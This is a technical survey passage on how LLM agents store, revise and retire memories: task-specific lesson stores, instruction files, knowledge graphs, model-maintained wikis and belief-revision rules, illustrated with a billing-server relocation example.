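Task-specific stores hold notes on experience that doesn't fit into code. Suppose the billing agent's first deployment failed because the agent restarted the server before copying the new settings file. A log would hold the whole session, but a task-specific store would hold only the useful lesson, in a note such as "copy the settings file before restarting".

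### From notes to manuals

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early form of this kind of store, used for a single task. The agent attempts the task, and the attempt is judged by a test, a simple rule or another model call. If the agent fails, a model reads the record and writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do instead. The agent starts again with the reflection in its prompt. It keeps only the last one to three reflections, so it never needs to search them.

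Reflexion tested written reflections on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as finding a spatula or chilling a tomato. With reflections, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. An agent that retried without them stopped improving after six or seven rounds. On questions about Wikipedia articles, showing the agent its previous attempt and having it write a reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than showing it the attempt alone. In both tests the agent retried the same task, so the results don't show that a reflection helps with a different one.

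In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) built an agent that draws rules from many tasks. The agent first collects attempts at practice tasks, using Reflexion to retry its failures. A model then compares a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or looks for what several successes have in common. It can add a rule to a list, or edit, upvote or downvote an existing one. A new rule starts with a count of two. Each upvote or edit adds one, each downvote subtracts one, and the program deletes the rule when the count reaches zero. When a new task arrives, the agent gets the whole list along with records of its most similar past successes.

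The count helps remove bad rules early, but it works poorly for rules that go out of date. If "deploy billing to region A" had received ten upvotes by April, the agent would need twelve downvotes to remove it.

In *AutoManual*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) thought ExpeL's rules were too general to be useful. They also warned of "path dependence", in which an agent copies the steps of an earlier success even though the situation has changed. In their system, one model attempts each task. A second model then decides whether the main error came from the rules or from a failure to follow them, and revises the rules. Each rule has a type, a description that begins with the situations it covers, an example, and a log of the attempts behind it. When the list grows too long, another model merges and deletes rules, and it can reread the original attempts first. A final step arranges the rules into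 a manual.

After 36 practice tasks, AutoManual's GPT-4-turbo agent used its manual to complete 97.4% of ALFWorld's 134 test tasks. Reflexion's agent did almost as well, but it had up to 12 tries at each task, while AutoManual's agent had practiced on different tasks. The weaker GPT-3.5-turbo reached 86.2% with a manual.

### Workflows and tips

Agent Workflow Memory (2024) saves written routines, called workflows, from tasks an agent has completed successfully on websites. Each workflow has a short explanation and a list of actions with blanks for the details. In a shopping workflow, for example, the agent searches for a type of product, opens the best match, selects the required color and size, and clicks "Buy Now". Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, report that Agent Workflow Memory raised success rates by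 a relative 24.6% on the web benchmark Mind2Web and 51.1% on WebArena. They also point out that it doesn't learn from failures.

In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had an agent learn lessons from both its successes and its failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and some advice. Before a task, the agent uses embedding search to find lessons from similar tasks. Afterward, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the right answer, and extracts several new lessons. The program adds these to the store without changing the old ones. The table gives success rates on WebArena, excluding its map tasks.

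| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Records of past attempts (Synapse) | 42.1% | 47.7% | 42.6% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 44.1% | 47.6% | 40.8% |
| ReasoningBank | 48.8% | 53.9% | 46.3% |

ReasoningBank did best with all three models and reduced the number of steps per task, from 9.7 to 8.3 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agent Workflow Memory had a much smaller advantage here than in the earlier results, and with Claude it did slightly worse than no memory.

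Fang and colleagues at IBM Research extract tips from clean successes, from errors the agent overcame, and from successes that took unnecessary steps. For example, if an agent empties a shopping cart by removing the items one at a time, the tip is to use the single command that empties it. A tip includes steps, a description of when to use it, and the ID of the run it came from.

On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, shopping and other applications, GPT-4.1 completed 69.6% of new tasks without the tips and 73.2% with them. AppWorld groups tasks into scenarios, each usually with three variants of the same task. The tips improved reliability across variants more than they improved the average success rate. The share of scenarios in which the agent completed every variant rose from 50.0% to 64.3%, and from 19.1% to 47.6% for the hardest scenarios.

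The agent's performance depended on which tips it received. When it received tips only from the three most similar past tasks, it completed 66.7% of tasks and 48.2% of scenarios, which was worse than with no tips. Tips also lowered its success rate to 94.4% on easy practice tasks that it had always completed without them.

### AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md

For coding agents, the usual task-specific store is an instruction file at the top level of a project. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads one called CLAUDE.md, and many other agents read AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 open-source projects with such files. The developer-written files in the study averaged 641 words. They typically describe the project's folders, the commands for building and testing it, and the conventions new code should follow.

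The agent program usually puts the whole file, and any files it imports, in the context window at the start of a session. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Memorix* that a file in a subfolder loads only when the agent works in that folder. Loading files automatically makes recall simple, as long as the program recognizes the file. When the researchers put nine test rules in CLAUDE.md, Claude Code followed them in 32 of 36 runs. The number fell to 14 when they put the same rules in AGENTS.md, because Claude Code didn't load that file automatically.

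Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether instruction files help. They collected 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file, and added 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of software issues from projects without one. Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task without a file and with one the agent had generated. They also attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' own files. A solution counted as correct if it passed the project's tests.

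The generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the new tasks, and the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Cost rose more clearly, by 20% to 23% with the generated files and by up to 19% with the developers' files.

Agents generally followed the instructions. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the cost. But the descriptions of the project's folders didn't help them reach the relevant code in fewer steps. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting human-written ones to instructions the agent couldn't find elsewhere in the project.

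The evidence on time and token use is mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) describes another study of OpenAI's Codex agents that reported savings in both, but didn't control for how the agent received the file. Success rates also don't measure some of the benefits. If a billing project's file prohibits direct calls to the production database, an agent that ignores the rule could still pass every test.

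Outdated reference material does more obvious harm. Zhang and colleagues gave agents documentation for software libraries and tested the code they wrote. Agents passed 75.6% of tasks using the machine-learning library Torch when they had documentation for the right version, 71.1% with no documentation, and 37.8% with documentation for the wrong versions. An instruction file that still gives the billing server's old location might do similar harm, since the agent reads it in every session.

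### What repeated rewriting does to lessons

ReasoningBank leaves old lessons unchanged, but many systems have a model revise their stored lessons after every task. Researchers at the University of Illinois and Tsinghua University tested the effects of these revisions in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*.

Their main experiment used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver sees pairs of colored grids and works out the rule that turns one into the other. They generated the puzzles by combining six ways of selecting objects, such as picking the largest, with seven ways of changing them, such as recoloring. They therefore knew which puzzles belonged together and could supply a correct solution to each.

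One experiment used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved without any memory. The model received the correct solutions one at a time and updated its written lessons after each, then attempted the same puzzles with the lessons in its prompt. After ten passes through the set, it solved 10 of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it solved 18. The paper's abstract gives the failure rate as 54%, but the detailed results show that this is roughly the share the model still solved.

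Over ten repeats, the model averaged 55.8% with one-at-a-time updates and 70.0% with a single update. Part of the fall from 100% is probably due to selection, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, and it might not have solved them all again. On a larger set of 33 puzzles, which gives a fairer comparison, the later updates lowered average accuracy from 55.1% after the first pass to 38.5% after the tenth.

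To find the cause, the researchers restricted what the model could do at each update. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy on new puzzles of the same types. In the conditions with a memory, accuracy was measured after 400 updates.

| Memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38.6% |
| Lessons the model can rewrite | 43.2% |
| Lessons it can add while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Lessons it can add or delete, but not rewrite | 64.0% |
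| Lessons it can add without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| The original puzzles with their solutions | 76.6% |

Preventing rewrites helped, and letting the model delete lessons helped further. Hiding the old lessons helped even more, probably because the model could no longer build on its earlier mistakes. But hiding them is impractical because the model keeps adding duplicates of lessons it can't see. Updating less often was also a partial remedy, raising accuracy from 43.2% to 59.0% when the model waited for 32 puzzles before each rewrite.

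The researchers also ruled out other explanations. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than four points, so prompt length alone can't explain the decline. Seven published memory systems each got worse in at least one setting. Stronger models with full control over their memory improved at first and then declined too. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80%, and then fell to 68%. An automatic search for better prompts recovered part of the loss, but the prompt it chose told the model to treat the lessons as tentative hints.

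In another test, the model could keep original episodes, delete them or turn them into lessons, and it mostly kept them. Using only the episodes gave it nearly all the benefit of memory, while using only the lessons did no better than having no memory. An agent that could only keep or delete episodes matched or beat the versions that wrote lessons.

Results on other benchmarks were less uniform. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of tasks without memory, 90% with lightly summarized records of past attempts, and 85% with the best rewriting method. On AppWorld, a rewriting method called ACE beat every version of the records with two of the four models. The researchers tried several ways of selecting records, which gave that approach more chances to get the top score.

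The researchers blame three kinds of mistakes for the decline. The model merges lessons from tasks that only look alike. It also drops the conditions under which a lesson applies. For example, one lesson from simulated science experiments recommends a lighter or an oven for changing a substance's state, even though some tasks require freezing. And when the model sees too many similar examples, it writes lessons that fit those examples but fail on small variations.

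The web page for *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* shows how one lesson changes over 50 rounds of updates. The first version mentions the maximum size of an object, which the solver needs, but the last refers only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute". The researchers argue that because the model generates each version anew, based partly on the previous one, unusual details tend to disappear and the lesson drifts toward what the model would typically write.

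A single bad lesson can do a lot of harm. In a simulated online shop, one stored workflow had the agent keep turning pages until a suitable item appeared, without defining "suitable". GPT-5.4-mini completed 7 of 50 purchases with all eight workflows and 14 without that one. Page turns fell from 421 to 181.

These results seem to conflict with ReasoningBank's, where lessons beat records of past attempts. One likely reason is that ReasoningBank never rewrites its lessons. Another is that saved solutions are especially useful for these puzzles, because code that solves one puzzle may need only small changes to solve the next. When the saved solutions were in plain language instead of code, accuracy was 70.4%, about the same as with the best method of writing lessons. The results are therefore stronger evidence against repeated rewriting than against lessons in general. The researchers accept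 that an agent can't keep adding raw episodes forever and will eventually need some form of abstraction.

### The benefits and costs of a narrow scope

A store for one project can be small enough to load in full. An agent that reads a 600-word file of billing notes at the start of each session on that project can't miss an entry because of a bad search, and few of the entries it reads are unrelated to billing.

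A narrow store can also use a format suited to its task. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a record for a single computer task that lists the remaining requirements, useful values such as file paths, and evidence that completed steps worked. It raised the success rate of the model Qwen3.5-27B on a set of desktop tasks from 31.6% to 62.2%, although the system's planning and checking steps probably account for some of the gain.

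Separate stores also prevent lessons from one task from interfering with those from another. In the Illinois experiments, an agent worked through 15 kinds of simulated science tasks. It scored 203 more points in total with lessons written separately for each kind than with lessons rewritten jointly. The joint store accumulated overgeneralized lessons about five times as fast.

The cost appears when several stores depend on the same fact. Suppose that by April the location of the billing server has spread to four places:

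- The billing project's AGENTS.md gives the location as region A.
- Its CLAUDE.md contains a copy of the same text.
- The web shop's AGENTS.md tells agents to abandon a billing request after 50 milliseconds, because requests normally take 5.
- A store of troubleshooting tips recommends checking region A's status page when payments fail.

The April notice comes up in a session on the billing project, and the agent corrects that project's AGENTS.md. The other three entries stay unchanged because nothing copies the correction to them. Even if each of the four entries independently had a 90% chance of being updated, the chance that all four would be right would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

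Suppose a request to region B takes 70 milliseconds, so every payment in the web shop times out. The agent working on the shop follows the troubleshooting tip, finds that region A is healthy, and concludes that the billing software is unreliable. It then saves a lesson that the shop should retry each payment three times. Somebody may eventually correct the time limit, but the mistaken lesson could remain in the store much longer.

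Within one project, developers can avoid the duplicate by having CLAUDE.md import AGENTS.md, which leaves one copy to correct. But an import wouldn't fix the web shop's time limit, because that entry depends on another entry rather than copying it.

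## Unified knowledge bases as graphs and wikis

With a unified knowledge base, the agent would correct the billing server's location once, and later sessions on billing, the web shop or failed payments would all use the new location. To build such a knowledge base, a model must pick out the statements in a session or document and file each under the right subject. Different systems store these statements as separate sentences, links in a graph or whole pages.

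### Facts extracted from conversation

Mem0 is a memory service for agents. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe its original design. After each exchange between a user and an assistant, a model reads the new messages, the ten messages before them and a summary of the conversation, and lists the facts worth keeping. For each fact, the program finds the ten most similar memories by embedding search. The model then chooses one of four operations:

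- Add the fact, if no existing memory is equivalent to it.
- Update an existing memory with extra detail.
- Delete a memory that the new fact contradicts.
- Ignore the fact, if nothing needs to change.

When the April notice arrives, the model should remove the region A entry and keep the region B entry. But it may treat region B as the location of an additional server and keep both. If it misreads the notice and deletes the wrong entry, the store no longer contains the correct location.

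Mem0 has since abandoned updates and deletions. In the version it dates to April 2026, the model only adds facts, so the old location and the new one both stay in the store. Mem0 says this roughly halves extraction time and lets the model focus on understanding the input. The new version also gives full weight to what the agent reports, such as a flight it has booked, whereas the old version often ignored such reports. This would help the billing agent, since most of its facts come from its own work, but it would also give the agent's mistakes full weight.

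According to Mem0, the new algorithm raised scores on two benchmarks by at least 20 points. Several parts changed at once, so we can't credit the gain to keeping old facts. An agent that reads both locations still has to work out which is current, as it would with a log.

### Facts as triples

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Zep's *Context Graph overview* gives the example "Kendra loves Adidas shoes". Kendra and the shoes are nodes in the graph, and "loves" is the link between them. The billing agent's records from March might become these triples:

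- (billing server, runs in, region A)
- (web shop, runs in, region A)
- (web shop, sends payments to, billing server)
- (deployment script, installs software on, billing server)

An agent that looks up the billing server can follow its links to the web shop and the script, which a search for the server's location could miss.

*Graph-based Agent Memory* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that graphs are the more general structure, because a log is a graph in which each entry links to the next. A graph can represent anything a log can, but a model still has to extract the right links. When Chhikara and colleagues added a graph to the original Mem0, the system did better on questions about time but worse on questions that required combining facts from several sessions.

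### Different names for the same thing

The machine may be called "the billing server" in one session and "the invoicing host" in another, and the graph should link both names to one entity. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) explains how the commercial memory service of that name does this. Zep keeps each incoming message or document in full, as an episode, and a model lists the people, places and things mentioned in it. For each one, Zep searches the graph for similar names and descriptions, and a model decides whether any result is the same entity. If so, Zep merges the two under the fullest name.

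If Zep fails to merge the two names, it may record the invoicing host in region B and still list the billing server in region A. Merging two different machines can be worse. If the company also has a billing test server and Zep merges it with the real one, the agent will conclude that the real server has moved to region C when engineers move only the test server there. Rasmussen and colleagues don't report how often such errors occur.

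HippoRAG 2, a research system described in *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025), keeps names separate and adds a synonym link between two names if the similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.8. A wrong link may mislead a search, but it doesn't combine the facts about two machines. In one graph built from 11,656 passages, the system added about 1.1 million synonym links, compared with 141,000 links that a model had extracted from the text.

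### When a fact was true

Zep stores four timestamps for each fact: when the fact became true, when it stopped being true, when Zep recorded it, and when Zep marked it as out of date. If a model finds that a new fact contradicts an old one, Zep keeps the old fact and sets its end date to the date the new fact became true.

If the agent reads the notice on 14 April, six days before the move, the graph will contain these entries:

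| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Marked out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing server runs in region A | 12 March | 20 April | 12 March | 14 April |
| Billing server runs in region B | 20 April | | 14 April | |

The server may have been in region A long before 12 March, but Zep uses the date of the message when a statement is in the present tense. An agent deploying on 16 April can see that the server hasn't moved yet. If the store had only the recording dates, the agent might deploy to region B four days early. The recording dates still help an engineer find out what the agent had on record when it made an earlier decision.

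*Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticizes Zep for ignoring time when it searches. Zep searches by keyword, by embedding and by following links outward from a node, and any of these methods may return a fact that is no longer true. Zep does include each fact's date range, so a model that receives both the region A and region B facts can choose between them. If the model receives only the region A fact, the date range shows that the fact is out of date but not where the server moved.

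### Searching outward from a matching fact

Some questions need facts from more than one document. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues give the example "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?" The article on Hort, a soccer player, says he was born in Montebello, New York, and another says Montebello is in Rockland County. An embedding search ranked Hort's article first, but the next results were articles on Horton Park in Minnesota and Hertfordshire in England. HippoRAG 2 found the triple (Erik Hort, born in, Montebello) and ranked the article on Montebello third.

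Its graph contains phrases, which are the subjects and objects of triples, and the passages they came from. Each passage has a link to every phrase extracted from it. HippoRAG 2 answers a question in four steps:

1. It uses embeddings to find the five triples closest to the question.
2. A model discards the triples that aren't relevant.
3. Up to five phrases from the remaining triples become starting points for a search of the graph.
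4. The program scores every node with an algorithm called Personalized PageRank and gives the highest-scoring passages to the model that writes the answer.

PageRank originally powered Google's search engine. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) explains the personalized version as a random walk in which a walker, at each step, either follows a random link or jumps back to a starting point. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. The system's first version, described in *HippoRAG* (2024), used the same algorithm but started from names in the question rather than from matching triples.

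The program can calculate the scores by repeating this update until they stop changing:

$$p_{\text{new}}(v) = (1-d)\,s(v) + d\sum_{u \text{ linked to } v}\frac{p(u)}{k(u)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the current score of node $v$, $s(v)$ is the share of restarts that go to it, and $k(u)$ is the number of links at node $u$. The damping factor $d$ is the chance that the walker follows a link instead of restarting. HippoRAG 2 sets it to 0.5.

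Suppose the question is "Which country is the billing server in?" The April notice says that the server is moving to region B, and the cloud provider's guide says that region B is in Ireland. The graph has three phrases (billing server, region B and Ireland) and two passages (the notice and the guide). It links the billing server to region B, region B to Ireland, and each passage to the two phrases it contains.

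The question matches the triple (billing server, runs in, region B), so half of the restarts go to each of those phrases. The scores change as follows:

| Node | Links | Start | After one update | After two updates | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing server | 2 | 0.500 | 0.313 | 0.344 | 0.333 |
| Region B | 4 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.406 | 0.400 |
| April notice | 2 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.125 | 0.133 |
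| Provider's guide | 2 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.067 |
| Ireland | 2 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.067 |

In the first update, for example, the notice gets half of the billing server's 0.5 and a quarter of region B's. These add up to 0.375, and multiplying by the damping factor gives 0.188.

The guide scores high enough to be retrieved even though it never mentions billing, so the model receives both passages and can answer "Ireland". An unconnected passage, such as the holiday calendar, would score zero in this simplified version. The full system gives every passage a small share of the restarts, based on its similarity to the question, so it can still find passages that lack the right links.

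Scores fall quickly with distance. If we add a document on data protection law that is linked only to Ireland, its score is 0.012, about a fifth of the guide's. In a graph with thousands of passages, many others could rank above it.

The graph also does not record when each triple is valid, so if the March triple is still there, the search may start from region A as well and return that region's country.

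Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues examined 100 questions for which the top five results missed at least one necessary passage. In 26 cases, the triples left after filtering contained no phrase from the necessary passages. In 50 cases, at least half the starting phrases came from those passages, but the graph search still failed to rank all the passages highly enough. Only two cases had no relevant phrase within one link of the starting phrases.

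*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) instead attributes many errors in these systems to entity extraction. The HippoRAG 2 analysis suggests that filtering and search are bigger problems, but it checked only whether relevant phrases were nearby, not whether the model had extracted the facts about them correctly.

### What a triple leaves out

Like a short summary, the triple (billing server, runs in, region B) leaves out detail. According to the April notice, the old address works until 30 April, but the graph loses this unless the model extracts it as a separate fact.

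*Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) tested Graphiti, the software that builds Zep's graphs, on 385 cases designed to be hard for memory systems. Among the categories it could attempt, Graphiti did best on facts with time qualifiers, where it succeeded 24% of the time. Stores that kept the original text scored between 82% and 100% in most categories.

Many of the cases depended on exact wording, and the search returned only the facts the model had written, not the original episodes. The results are therefore good evidence that these facts are a poor substitute for the original text. But Zep keeps the episodes and links each fact to its source episode, so an agent that suspects a detail is missing can look there.

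### Wikis maintained by a model

A wiki page can hold details that a triple leaves out. In *LLM Wiki*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) proposed that a model write and maintain a wiki for its user. The user collects articles, notes and other sources, which the model reads but never changes. The model writes the pages, following a file of instructions on how to organize and maintain them. Karpathy argues that with ordinary RAG a model has to piece information together again for every question, whereas with a wiki it does this once and keeps the result current.

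The model performs three operations:

- **Ingest:** It reads a new source, writes a summary page and updates the other pages the source affects, which may be 10 to 15. It also updates an index of the wiki and adds an entry to a log.
- **Query:** It reads the index, opens the relevant pages and writes an answer with citations. A useful answer can become a new page.
- **Lint:** It looks for contradictions, outdated claims, missing links and pages that no other page links to. (Programmers use "lint" for automatic checks on code.)

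After the agent ingests the April notice, the page on the billing server might read:

> **Billing server**
>
> The billing server runs in [region B] from 20 April (April notice). It was previously in [region A] (server inventory, 12 March), and its region A address works until 30 April. The [web shop] sends it payment requests, which should have taken about 5 milliseconds while both were in region A. We need a new estimate. The [deployment script] contains the server's address and needs changing.

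To write this page, the model has to infer that the move affects the web shop and the script, which the notice doesn't mention. Links from an earlier version of the page would help. But if the model updates only the location, the other pages may stay wrong until it lints the wiki.

Karpathy argues that people abandon wikis because the work of maintaining them grows faster than the benefits, while a model doesn't get bored and can update 15 files with almost no effort. Some commenters on the proposal were less confident. One asked how, as the model keeps rewriting pages, to stop details from disappearing or its errors from becoming accepted as fact. Another limits the model's regular checks to changed pages and their neighbors, because checking the whole wiki is expensive. This can miss a contradiction between two unchanged pages, so they also run occasional full checks.

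Finding the right page also becomes harder as a wiki grows. Karpathy says the index works well for about 100 sources and hundreds of pages. One commenter, whose wiki has some 7,500 notes, uses keyword and embedding search.

Later versions of the idea differ in how they treat outdated claims. According to *Beyond Memory* (2026), the LLM Wiki v2 project overwrites them, while the paper's own system keeps them in place.

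GitHub Next's *WikiKB* relies much less on a model. It stores documents, web pages and discussions as text in the wiki that comes with every GitHub project, along with their sources, tags and git history. It needs only a small embedding model that runs on an ordinary processor to add and search pages, although users can connect an LLM to summarize pages or answer questions. An LLM doesn't rewrite documents when they are added, so this step can't introduce the errors that worry Karpathy's readers. But the March inventory and the April notice would be separate pages, and a person or an agent would still have to mark the first as out of date.

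### Letting the agent organize the wiki

*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested SOMEM, a system in which the agent decides how to divide its memory into pages. The agent can split a broad topic, combine related facts or move a paragraph to another page. The original records stay unchanged, and a footnote after each statement gives the event's date and links to the supporting records.

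Before accepting an edit, the program checks that the records are unchanged and that the footnotes and links lead to real entries. It then uses the accepted pages to build a timeline, an index of links and a list of recent entries. To correct the billing server's location, the agent therefore has to edit only the server's topic page, and the program updates the timeline.

To answer a question, the agent starts with the recent entries, a list of files and a short page of standing information, such as the user's preferences. It can then search, read pages, follow links and check the original records until it has enough evidence.

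Fu and colleagues tested SOMEM on LoCoMo, a benchmark with 1,540 questions about ten long conversations. With GPT-6 Luna as the model, SOMEM answered 89.0% correctly. Accuracy fell to 80.3% when the agent had no access to the original records, but only to 86.0% when it had no access to the topic pages. Removing access to the timeline, the link index or the other aids made no clear difference.

The agent therefore relied more on the original records than on the pages it had written. The conversations average about 26,000 tokens each, so they may be short enough to search without much organization. Topic pages could matter more in a store covering years of work.

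SOMEM also had trouble with facts that changed. On LongMemEval-S, another test of memory for past conversations, it correctly answered 77.6% of questions about updated facts, while the same model reading the whole history answered 92.3%. SOMEM reached 91.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model, so the choice of model may explain much of the difference.

Building SOMEM's memory and answering the LoCoMo questions with GPT-6 Luna cost about $230, compared with less than $7 for Mem0. Discounts for repeated input would lower SOMEM's cost to about $96. Building the memory accounted for roughly half of the full price, so Karpathy's estimate that maintenance costs almost nothing looks too optimistic for a system like this. In separate runs with two other models, SOMEM made five to seven model calls and took about 20 seconds per question.

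### Long paths and unreliable pages

An agent may have to read several pages to find one fact. If someone asks which country processes the web shop's payments, the agent may follow links from the index to the pages on the web shop, the billing server and region B, and then to the provider's guide. Each step adds text to the context window and gives the model another chance to choose the wrong link.

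The agent may also stop too early. In *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026), an agent reading a similar wiki decides after each page whether it has enough evidence. If the web shop's page still lists billing as running in region A, the agent may stop there without opening the billing page.

A page with footnotes can still contain errors. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that SOMEM can check whether a footnote leads to a real record, but not whether the agent has understood that record. If the agent misreads the April notice and writes "region C", the edit will pass as long as the footnote leads to the notice.

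An agent can sometimes catch these mistakes by returning to the source. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes WikiTrace, which links an agent's lessons to records of the attempts behind them. In one task, a lesson from a failed attempt wrongly ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent read the record of the successful attempt, saw that the procedure had worked, corrected the lesson and completed the task. An agent with the same lessons but no records followed the wrong lesson and failed. With the model GLM-5.3-flash, WikiTrace averaged 92.7 across three sets of tasks, only 1.8 points more than lessons alone.

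## Rules for adding, revising and withdrawing entries

A memory store could count as rule-governed whether code enforces its rules or a prompt only states them, but the guarantees are very different. SOMEM's program rejects an edit if a footnote has no valid target, and the agent can't bypass this check. A prompt instruction to cite sources works only if the model follows it.

### Requested and enforced rules

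A requested rule is an instruction to the model, while an enforced rule is a check that software makes regardless of what the model does. Models follow many instructions but not all. In the *Memorix* experiments, for example, Claude Code occasionally failed to follow its instructions.

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes Kumiho, a memory system that filters deprecated items out of every database search unless someone explicitly asks for them. For facts that have changed, Kumiho relies on prompting the agent to prefer the most recent memory.

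The difference mattered in Kumiho's own deployment, where a user's favorite color was blue on 5 February and black on 7 February. A later search for "favorite color" returned both entries, with a score of 4.70 for blue and 3.27 for black. The filter couldn't exclude the old entry because both were versions of a single item that wasn't deprecated. The model had to use the dates to answer correctly.

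### Where rules apply

The table gives an example rule for each point where the billing agent's store could have one. A program can check part of each rule, but the rest requires judgment, usually by a model.

| Point | Example rule | A program can check | Someone must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Save what a tool or notice reported, not guesses | Whether the entry cites a record | Whether the record supports the entry |
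| Type and source | Give every entry a subject, a type, a source and a date | Whether the fields are filled in | Whether the type is right |
| Precedence | An operations notice overrides a web page | Where each entry came from | Which sources deserve more trust |
| Contradiction | A server has one location at a time | Whether one server has two current locations | Whether "the invoicing host" is the billing server |
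| Expiry | Check an address again after 30 days | The date | How long such facts usually last |
| Withdrawal | When an entry changes, flag whatever the agent derived from it | Which entries link to it | Whether each link reflects a real dependence |

Rules for adding entries matter because an agent can record a temporary problem as a permanent one. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sees a few timeouts and saves "API X failed". The agent then avoids the API, so it never sees evidence that the API has recovered. The paper's system, BeliefMem, saves several candidate explanations, such as a permanent failure and a temporary limit on requests, and gives each a probability. New evidence of strength $\Delta$ raises a candidate's probability from $p$ to $1-(1-p)(1-\Delta)$, up to a maximum of 0.99. For example, evidence of strength 0.4 raises a probability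 of 0.5 to 0.7. The agent sees all the candidates when it searches, so it still has a reason to try the API again.

Rules on type and source determine what information later checks can use. In Kumiho, the agent supplies a title, a summary and one of five types (summary, decision, fact, reflection or error). *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026), a joint statement from a summit on AI data infrastructure, argues that agents should also record what they know not to be true, including failed actions and rejected hypotheses. If the billing agent has already ruled out region C, recording this could save it from checking again.

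Some facts come with an expiry date, as the billing server's old address does. For other facts, a system can gradually reduce its confidence. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes Nous, which stores a probability for each possible value of a fact. If no new evidence arrives for a time $\Delta t$, the probability of value $v$ becomes

$$p_t(v) = \lambda^{\Delta t}\,p_0(v) + \frac{1-\lambda^{\Delta t}}{n}$$

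where $n$ is the number of possible values and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast confidence fades. With two possible regions and $\lambda = 0.99$ per day, 95% confidence in region B would fall to about 75% after 60 days. BeliefMem handles age differently. It leaves the probabilities alone and ranks older entries lower in searches, which makes an old fact harder to find but no less certain. Singh's experiments never triggered the fading rule, so we don't know how well it works.

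### Storing the reasons for a belief

Research on the other three points (precedence, contradiction and withdrawal) began long before language models. *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), by Jon Doyle, describes a program that records the justifications for each belief. The program labels a belief "in" while at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise. A justification can require some beliefs to be in and others to be out. Requiring a belief to be out is useful for defaults, such as "use the address in the inventory unless there is a notice that the server has moved".

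In March, the billing agent's records would have these justifications:

- **The billing server is in region A:** the inventory lists it there, and there is no notice of a move.
- **A billing request takes about 5 milliseconds:** the billing server and the web shop are both in region A, and requests within a region usually take that long.
- **The deployment script has the right address:** the billing server is in region A, and the script uses the region A address.
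- **The web shop should give up after 50 milliseconds:** a billing request takes about 5.

When the move takes effect, the first justification fails because there is now a notice. The program labels the region A belief "out" and checks every belief that relies on it. The estimate and the script lose their only justifications, so the program labels them "out" too. It then checks what relies on those and does the same to the web shop's time limit, even though the April notice didn't mention it.

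Suppose that region B is in the next town, and on 21 April a monitoring tool measures billing requests at 5 milliseconds. The measurement gives the estimate a second justification, so the estimate and the time limit both stay in when the first justification fails. The script still goes out, because a short delay doesn't make its address correct.

A measurement from March wouldn't help in the same way, because it describes the delay while the server was still in region A. A second reason is independent only if it would hold without the first, and this one depends on the server's location. The program would detect this dependence only if the justification for using the measurement included the location.

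Doyle's program also rules out circular support. If the estimate and the time limit are each other's only remaining justification, both go out. The program doesn't delete anything, so if engineers cancel the move and withdraw the notice, all four beliefs come back in without new reasoning.

The program depends on whatever software does the reasoning to report its justifications. Software that follows explicit logical rules can do this easily, but a language model may write "5 milliseconds" without recording why.

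### The AGM theory

In *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985), Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out conditions that any rational change of belief should meet. Their theory, known as AGM after their initials, does not prescribe how to store the beliefs.

In AGM, an agent's beliefs are a set of logical sentences $K$ that already includes everything that follows from them. In symbols, $K = \mathrm{Cn}(K)$, where $\mathrm{Cn}$ stands for all the logical consequences of a set. There are three ways to change it:

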